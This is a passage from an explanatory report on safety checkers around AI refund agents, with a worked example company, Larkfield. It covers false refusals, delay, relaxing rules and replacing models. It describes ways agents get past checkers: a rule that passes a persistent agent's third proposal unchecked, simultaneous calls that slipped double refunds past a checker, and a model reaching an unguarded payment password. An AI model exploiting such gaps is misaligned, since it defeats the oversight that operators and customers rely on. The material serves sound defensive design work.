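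The conditions also help explain ActGov's losses. The ordinary tasks in its tests contained no attacks, so the checker had little to prevent, but every false refusal could ruin a task.

Larkfield can test the conditions for each rule separately. If its payment software already rejects refunds above the price paid, a second check of the price will add little. The software probably doesn't enforce the daily limit per customer, so that check could help. Before writing a rule, Larkfield should look through past refunds to see how often the agent would have broken it.

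How much a checker helps also depends on the model. With the more capable GPT-5.2, the success rate on the airline tasks rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but the researchers didn't repeat that experiment, and results got worse on three tasks where the checks intervened. JevAct raised the share of airline tasks solved in all three runs for four models and lowered it for two. It raised that share for all eight models on telecom tasks, but the gain disappeared in a test where a different language model played the customer. Real customers differ from both simulations, so Larkfield should run its own trial.

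### Delay and computation

Fixed rules take very little time to check. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.2 milliseconds per decision in a short series of tests. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), permission checks, content checks and logging together took well under 0.2 per cent of the total time, because the agent's language model took seconds to respond. Monitoring at the operating-system level takes more time. *ActPlane* (2026) measured 1.9 to 8.4 per cent extra running time in tests where no rule had to block anything.

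Most of the delay comes from language models inside the checker. *VIGIL* (2026) took 4.38 seconds per recorded task, of which 92.5 per cent went to a single call to a language model that translated written rules into logic. The check itself took 0.27 seconds. A company can remove most of the delay by reusing a stored translation.

Another way to save time is to use the language model only for difficult cases. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), having a language model judge every action would have added 2.4 seconds per task. Simpler checks settled all but 3.1 per cent of the decisions, which cut the average delay to 0.073 seconds. AgentBouncer needed the same approach to be usable. An average programming task involved 28,167 decisions, and fixed rules and stored answers handled all but about eight. Without them, Joos and Pradel estimate that each task would have cost $13 and taken more than 25 hours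 to check. Even with them, the checker added 79 per cent to the running time and 38 per cent to the language-model bill, or less than half a cent per task.

Rejections also create work for the agent. *PolicyGuard* (2026) found that an existing checker, ToolGuard, lengthened conversations by 19 to 28 per cent because agents kept retrying. PolicyGuard's own checklist, which explains how to fix the problem, lengthened them by 3 to 13 per cent. Some extra work is useful. JevAct made GPT-4.1 read 28 per cent more text on telecom tasks, but one of its checks is meant to stop agents from giving up too early.

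At Larkfield, the clerks' queue adds far more delay than the software. If each blocked action waits four hours for review, the 293 blocks add an average of seven minutes per action across the day's 10,000 actions. The customers affected by the 198 false refusals bear much of that delay.

### Caution about an uncertain environment

A checker blocks more actions when it has to allow for uncertainty, as the shield did for the vehicle with an inexact distance sensor. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) describes the same caution in autonomous systems generally.

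The same happens when the probabilities are uncertain. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an action whose risk is between 10 and 30 per cent, when the owner accepts up to 20 per cent. A cautious shield uses the 30 per cent figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10 per cent and allows it.

Suppose Larkfield wants its agent to send replacement chairs before customers return the broken ones, as long as at most 20 per cent of customers keep both. In a trial with 50 customers, 5 kept both, which is 10 per cent. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence for n customers:

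margin = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

With 50 customers, the margin is 19 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 29 per cent, and a cautious checker would block the replacements. If the observed rate stayed at 10 per cent, the checker would need about 185 customers before it could allow them.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) notes that a guarantee for a whole period needs stricter limits on each decision, because repeated decisions compound the uncertainty. If Larkfield wanted 95 per cent confidence across 100 such estimates together, the 0.05 in the formula would become 0.0005, and each estimate would need about 415 customers.

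When a checker blocks a replacement, Larkfield can't collect the data that would show the replacement was acceptable. The shielding researchers found that cautious shields could stop an agent from exploring large parts of its environment, including safe ones. In one simulation, the caution didn't make the agent safer, because the shield kept it on a familiar but imperfect route. The researchers occasionally let the agent try a random action without the shield. Larkfield could test blocked replacements more safely by having clerks approve a sample of them and record what happened.

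### Pressure to loosen the rules

People who are repeatedly interrupted look for ways around the interruptions, as one pilot predicted would happen with the F-16's collision-avoidance system. Users of Claude Code did this with its approval requests, 97 per cent of which they approved, according to Anthropic. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written standing permissions for commands, many broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off.

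Designers also respond to impatience. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic checker with two stages. The first, which is quick and cautious, blocked 8.5 per cent of acceptable actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the dangerous ones in a set of 52 real cases. The second reconsiders whatever the first blocks, which reduced false refusals to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. JevAct limits frustration by rejecting a proposed change at most twice, then letting the agent's next proposal through unchecked. That may suit a tool meant to improve performance, but it lets a persistent agent get a forbidden action through.

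Larkfield's managers will face the same temptation. Suppose they relax several rules, which halves the false refusals but doubles the specification gap. The checker now blocks 99 acceptable actions and 90 harmful ones. The review bill falls from £879 to £567, the share of blocks that are correct rises from 32 to 48 per cent, and fewer customers complain, but ten harmful actions a day get through instead of five.

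This could still be a reasonable decision. Larkfield saves £312 a day and accepts five more harmful actions, so it saves money overall if each of them costs less than about £62. A $430 refund to a thief costs much more than that. Before relaxing any rules, Larkfield should run a collection of known harmful refunds through the old and new rules and count how many more the new ones let through.

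## What happens when the model behind the checker must change

Larkfield's rules, test cases and review queue all come from working with one model. The vendor will eventually withdraw that model and may update it without notice before then. A checker eases lock-in if it makes these changes cheaper or safer, but worsens it if Larkfield has to rebuild the checker for every new model or if the checker keeps a poor model in service longer.

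### A guarantee that holds for any model

The proof about Larkfield's refund limit covers any call a model could propose, so it still holds after a planned replacement or an update the vendor installs overnight. After either change, Larkfield would have to retest only how well the agent does its job. Its auditors would also have less to review if they had approved the refund process because of the checker rather than the model's record.

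Larkfield can also use the checker's log to notice a silent update. If the share of blocked actions jumps from 3 to 8 per cent on a day when nobody changed the rules, either the model or the customers have changed.

However, a guarantee can depend on a model's behavior without anyone noticing. Suppose the current model always sends one tool call and waits for the result, but the replacement sends several at once, and two of them refund order 4417. The checker may allow both refunds, because its proof assumed one call at a time, which was true only because the old model worked that way. Larkfield can fix this by having the checker queue the calls, so that the assumption no longer depends on the model.

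A more capable replacement may also try things the old model never tried. If a script could reach the payment password all along, the guarantee never covered that route, and the old agent's clean record was due to luck or lack of skill.

### How Simplex let engineers replace running software

The Simplex architecture was originally meant to make upgrades safe. It hands control to a simple controller when a complex one is about to cause trouble. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes why factories kept outdated software. In one anecdote, a research department found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality, and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The change to the control software was small, but the technician who wrote that software had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production.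 The line manager persuaded the company not to install the improvement.

Components from outside suppliers made this worse, because the supplier decided when they changed. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi call this the "vendor-driven upgrade problem" in *Evolving dependable real-time systems*. Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote doesn't solve it. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

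Simplex instead judges a new controller by what happens to the machine. Its safety conditions don't mention the controller's internal workings, so two very different programs can both satisfy them. Sha and colleagues replace one program with another in four stages:

1. They start the new program alongside the old one.
2. They give it the current inputs and any stored information it needs. It computes its outputs, which the system monitors but doesn't use.
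3. They wait until those outputs settle or match the old program's closely enough.
4. They turn off the old program's output and turn on the new one's. They can then delete the old program.

When several programs have to change together, the system waits until all the new ones are ready and then switches to them at the same moment. If any switch fails, the system returns to the old set.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a computer keeps balancing it. They invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. According to the researchers, the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the method to a machine that deposits thin films on computer chips. *Dynamic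 control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998), by the same researchers, describes detecting faults from the path the physical system follows, which again requires no knowledge of what is wrong inside the new program.

### Moving the refund agent in stages

Larkfield could copy most of this procedure. It would send each new complaint to both models, carry out only the old model's proposals, and record what the checker would have done with the new model's.

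This works well for the first step of a conversation but less well after that. If the old model asks the customer for a photograph and the new one would have asked for a delivery date, her next message doesn't answer the new model's question. For longer conversations, Larkfield needs to simulate customers or have the new model serve a small share of real ones from start to finish.

During the switch, the total that each customer has already received that day must stay in the checker. If the old agent kept that total in its own notes, every customer would get a fresh allowance on the day of the change. Conversations already under way can finish with the old model, as long as the vendor still runs it.

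That condition is the main difference from Simplex, where the old controller stays on the machine as the fallback. Larkfield can return to its old model only until the vendor turns it off, and after that its only fallback is the clerks.

A safe upgrade may also bring little benefit. *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*, by Kloos and Majumdar, studies a supervisor that runs a new controller but switches to the old one whenever the new one is about to break a safety rule. In the paper's main example, the new controller ran 75.4 per cent of the time. But switching between the controllers made the system swing further and further from its target, even though each controller was stable alone. To prevent this, the supervisor had to wait much longer before switching back to the new controller, which then ran only 6.3 per cent of the time. Kloos and Majumdar calculate that no supervisor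 with the same limit on switching could have reached 7 per cent.

They chose this example to show the problem, so the loss will often be smaller. The equivalent at Larkfield would be a new model whose proposals the checker keeps referring to clerks. The upgrade would cause no bad refunds, but the clerks would be doing most of the work.

### Checkers fitted to one component's faults

Software engineers studied the opposite risk before language models existed. Companies often built systems from off-the-shelf components that they couldn't change or fully inspect, and put "protective wrappers" around them. *On Systematic Design of Protectors for Employing OTS Items* (Popov, Riddle and colleagues, 2001) uses the example of a boiler with an off-the-shelf controller. A wrapper sits between the controller and the boiler's sensors, valves and burner. It can replace a suspicious message, reset the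 controller or shut the boiler down.

The wrapper acts on several kinds of warning sign. One is a command to turn the burner off when the temperature is low and falling, which would be wrong for any controller. Another is a temperature close to a limit where other customers have reported trouble with this product. The second check is useful, but if the plant buys a different controller, the check may guard against a fault that no longer exists and miss the new product's faults.

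Popov and colleagues therefore recommend recording what each part of the wrapper assumes and where the assumption came from. When a new version of the component arrives, engineers can check whether the assumptions still hold and reuse the wrapper if they do. They also warn that wrappers are often complex and are as likely to contain defects as other software of similar complexity. Larkfield could make the same kind of record:

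| Part of the checker | What it relies on | What to do when the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above the price paid | Larkfield's policy and order records | Keep it |
| Daily limit per customer | Policy, and calls handled one at a time | Keep it, but test simultaneous calls |
| Extra review of complaints about wobbly legs | The current model's generosity | Test whether it is still needed |
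| Code that reads tool calls | The vendor's format | Adapt it and test it again |
| A language model that judges where a card number came from | That judge's accuracy | Measure it again if the judge changes too |

A checker that assumes less about the model costs more to build, because it has to handle simultaneous calls, badly written amounts and endless retries even if the current model never produces them. *Protective Wrapping of Off-the-Shelf Components* (van der Meulen, Riddle and colleagues, 2005) says that this extra cost is easier to justify the more likely the extra behaviours are. They may be very unlikely in a component that stays the same for twenty years. But when the owner must replace a hosted model every year or so, some of them will probably appear within a year or two, so Larkfield should pay for the more general checker.

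A long list of warning signs is different from general rules about safe conduct. van der Meulen and colleagues point out that each added sign prevents some uncontrolled failures and causes some false alarms, and that designers usually don't know how often either will happen. They may therefore be unable to tell whether the wrapper has made the system more reliable overall. In *Wrapping the Future*, Anderson, Randell and Romanovsky report positive results from a wrapper around an off-the-shelf controller for a simulated steam boiler, but a simulation with one controller can't show how well a wrapper would work after that controller was replaced.

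### How a checker can keep a poor model in service

Even a checker that works with any model may delay replacement, because it removes the failures that managers notice. Before Larkfield had a checker, a run of bad refunds might have persuaded the board to pay for a better model. Now the checker blocks bad refunds, and the remaining losses come from customers the agent wrongly turns away. The checker can't prevent these losses, and they seldom appear in any report.

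This argument is about incentives, and the effect may be small in a company that regularly compares its model with others. Verint's experience suggests that many companies don't make that comparison until they have to. Casey and colleagues write that the output of Verint's old model, Claude 3 Haiku, was good enough for current business use. Verint replaced the model because it was nearing the end of its life. The team compared the alternatives and chose Qwen3-32B as the main replacement. It was cheaper and faster than the old model, and it gave correct answers to Verint's own questions more often, by an estimated 10 percentage points (90 per cent interval 4 to 16).

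The case shows how much a company can lose by keeping a model that is merely good enough, but it doesn't show that checkers cause delay, because the system had no verified checker. A defender of wrapping could add that the factories Sha and colleagues described kept old software because they had no safe way to try anything new, which a checker provides. A checker could plausibly lower both the risk of changing the model and the pressure to change it.

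### Moving the rules to another platform

Larkfield could also become dependent on the company that supplies the checker. The rule that no refund may exceed the price paid is one line in any rule language, and so is easy to translate. It is harder to move the way a platform combines rules. Suppose Larkfield has these two rules, in this order:

1. Permit refunds under $500.
2. Forbid refunds to accounts under investigation.

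Cedar would deny a $430 refund to an account under investigation, but a platform that applied the first matching rule would allow it. The policy would change even though the text of both rules stayed the same.

The proofs don't carry over either, because Cedar's theorems don't cover the same rules written in another language. Larkfield would also have to reconnect its order database and payment records and keep the meaning of each field the same. If "value" meant the price paid on the old platform and the list price on the new one, Larkfield would issue wrong refunds again. A shield also has a world model, which may use its supplier's own file format and software. If the shield's permissions were based on the old agent's logs, it may need new logs.

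Because Cedar is open source, Larkfield could keep its rules and run them elsewhere, which solves part of the problem. It should also keep a set of decided refunds outside any platform, each with the facts and the correct answer. Before moving, it can run these refunds through the old and new checkers and examine every disagreement. This would reveal the refund to an account under investigation, provided the set included such a case.

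### What surveys say about switching models

In IBM's *The Calculus of AI Sovereignty*, a survey of 1,000 senior executives, 71 per cent said switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult, and only 9 per cent said they understood their AI dependencies very well. According to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*, IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed executives from 16 countries and 17 industries between February and April 2026.

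Pipeline reports on a survey by the automation company Zapier in which 66 per cent of executives had attempted a migration, and 58 per cent of those said that it had failed or had taken much more effort than they expected. Even so, 89 per cent of executives believed that they could switch vendors within four weeks. eCommerceNews notes that the survey included only organisations with paid AI contracts.

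The second pair of figures is more useful than the first because it comes from people who had tried to switch. But it combines failed projects with ones that overran, and the difference matters a lot to someone deciding whether to do the same. IBM and Zapier both sell products to companies worried about lock-in. The figures don't include a cost in money, and neither survey separates companies with a checker from those without one.

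*Prompt Migration* reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move to a new model the first time. After the team had built a fixed set of tests, later moves took a couple of weeks. The team ran the tests on the new model, rewrote the prompts for the tasks that failed, and repeated this until everything passed. It then ran its current workload, and if anything broke, it added the failure to the tests and started again.

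### What developers did when models disappeared

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for changes that moved software away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. He estimates that 82 per cent of the changes he could match to a retirement that had already happened came after the shutdown date. Half of all the changes came more than 39 days after that date.

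That doesn't mean that 82 per cent of the programs had broken. Two people read a sample of the changes. Among the real migrations made after a shutdown, they classed 40 per cent as repairs to a working product and 45 per cent as planned changes that mentioned no failure. Kim's search included error messages such as "model_not_found", which probably helped it find late repairs. The projects were public and many were small, so a company with paying customers may prepare earlier, although popular projects migrated no earlier than unknown ones.

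Longer notice generally helped. Most changes were late when models were retired with 60 to 76 days' notice, but only about 13 per cent were late when an OpenAI service was retired with a year's notice. There were exceptions, such as an OpenAI model with six months' notice, for which 97 per cent of changes were late. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, which is about as long as Tursio's first migration took. A company that waits for the announcement before it builds its tests may not finish in time.

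The code changes were usually small. The median was 6 new lines for programs that only sent prompts, 63 for programs with tools or agents, and 693 for programs built on a specially trained model. Only 8 per cent of the changes that named a new model moved to a different provider. This is consistent with lock-in, but many developers may have found their provider's recommended successor good enough.

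A few projects already sent their requests through a layer of software that can connect to several providers. Kim's figures don't support his claim that such a layer makes the repair smaller. The median change was 20 added lines with a layer and 8 without. Projects with a layer are probably larger, so the comparison doesn't show that layers make the work harder either. Projects with a layer were late about as often as those without, at 70 and 72 per cent. A checker is also a layer between the model and the rest of the software, and such a layer doesn't prepare anyone for a model's retirement unless somebody uses it to test a second model.

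Some programs failed without anyone noticing. One pet application answered "Golden Retriever" to every photograph because its code turned the retired model's error into a fixed reply. If Larkfield's software turned the same error into an apology, customers would get no refunds, and the checker would report no violations because it would have no proposals to check. Larkfield should therefore set an alarm for unusually few proposals as well as for unusually many blocks.

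### A test with a second model

Larkfield can measure how much its checker depends on the current model by putting another model behind it, well before the vendor announces a withdrawal:

1. Collect past complaints with known correct outcomes, and add attempts at fraud and other refunds that Larkfield must refuse.
2. Build a copy of the order and payment systems that staff can reset after each run.
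3. Reject any model that can't reliably produce the required format, as Verint did.
4. Run the current model on every task, and then the second model with the same prompt, rules and data. Repeat each task several times, because the answers vary.
5. Adapt the prompt and the checker to the second model, record every change, and run everything again on tasks that nobody used while making the changes.
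6. Run the old model behind the changed checker.

The last step shows whether Larkfield has made its checker more general or has only fitted it to a different model. Suppose the results for 500 tasks are:

| | Current model | Second model, nothing changed | Second model, after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that broke a written rule | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Harmful actions that no rule covered | 4 | 5 | 5 |
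| Acceptable actions blocked | 10 | 45 | 8 |
| Tasks completed correctly | 390 | 370 | 420 |
| Rules or connecting code changed | – | 0 | 3 |

The two rule violations are the most important result. Both were double refunds from simultaneous calls, which shows that the guarantee had depended on the old model sending one call at a time. Staff found them by comparing the payment records with the rules, whereas the checker's own log showed two correct approvals.

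Most of the 45 wrong blocks occurred because the second model wrote "$430.00" where the checker expected "430". Larkfield changed the code that reads amounts, added the queue, and dropped the extra review of wobbly-leg complaints, which the second model handled well. Only dropping the review changed a rule. The difference between 4 and 5 harmful actions is too small to mean anything.

Such a test can't replace the proof, even if it finds no violations. If a fraction p of runs breaks a rule, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is still 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Seeing no violations in 500 runs is therefore compatible with a true rate of 0.6 per cent. If Larkfield's 10,000 daily actions broke rules at that rate, there would be 60 violations a day. The test is much better at measuring performance and at finding false assumptions so that they can be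 corrected.

If a language model decides which tasks succeeded, Larkfield has to correct for the judge's mistakes. Casey and colleagues compared their best automatic judge with people. On Verint's own questions, it accepted about 90 per cent of the correct answers, but also about 38 per cent of the wrong ones. Let t and f be those two rates, and let c be the true share of correct answers. The judge then accepts this share:

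q = tc + f(1 − c) = f + (t − f)c

With t = 0.905 and f = 0.375, the difference between two models' judge scores is about half the true difference. If the second model scores 5 points higher, the best estimate of the real gain is about 9 points, and the uncertainty grows in the same proportion. Casey and colleagues used a fuller statistical method that also accounts for how few answers people had checked. People need to do those checks only once for each set of questions, and can reuse them each time the model changes.

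### When a replacement pays for itself

Suppose Larkfield doesn't have to change models yet but wants to know whether it should. The clerks' reviews cost £879 a day, or about £321,000 a year. Maintaining the rules and running the checker bring the total to £400,000. In the test, the second model completed 30 more tasks out of 500 (6 per cent). If Larkfield handles 500,000 complaints a year and each extra success is worth £5, keeping the weaker model loses £150,000 a year.

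Replacing the model would cost £600,000 once, for engineering, testing, approval and training. Larkfield still needs a checker around the new model, though fewer wrong blocks bring its yearly cost down to £350,000. Let R be the one-off cost, w the yearly cost of the present checker, v the value lost each year with the weaker model, and w′ the yearly cost of the checker around the new one. The replacement pays for itself after this many years:

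T = R / (w + v − w′)

| Case | One-off cost | Saved each year | Years to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | £600,000 | £200,000 | 3 |
| Larkfield ignores the value lost | £600,000 | £50,000 | 12 |
| Larkfield assumes the new model needs no checker | £600,000 | £550,000 | 1.1 |
| Rules, tests and approvals carry over | £300,000 | £200,000 | 1.5 |
| Staff must rebuild a checker fitted to the old model | £800,000 | £200,000 | 4 |

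The second and third rows show the mistakes to avoid. A manager who considers only what the checker costs will keep the old model almost indefinitely, because most of the benefit of replacement comes from work the old model fails to do. A vendor who compares the full cost of wrapping with the price of a new model will make replacement look far too attractive.

The last two rows show how the checker's design affects lock-in. With the same models and daily savings, replacement becomes worthwhile after a year and a half if the checker carries over to the new model, but only after four years if it was fitted to the old one.

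These payback times must also be shorter than the life of the new model. If its host withdraws it after two years, a replacement that needs three years to recover its cost will lose money. If Larkfield's current model has just a few months left, waiting would only postpone the cost of the move. A company that has to change models about once a year, as Verint does, would save £300,000 at every change by keeping its rules and tests independent of the model.
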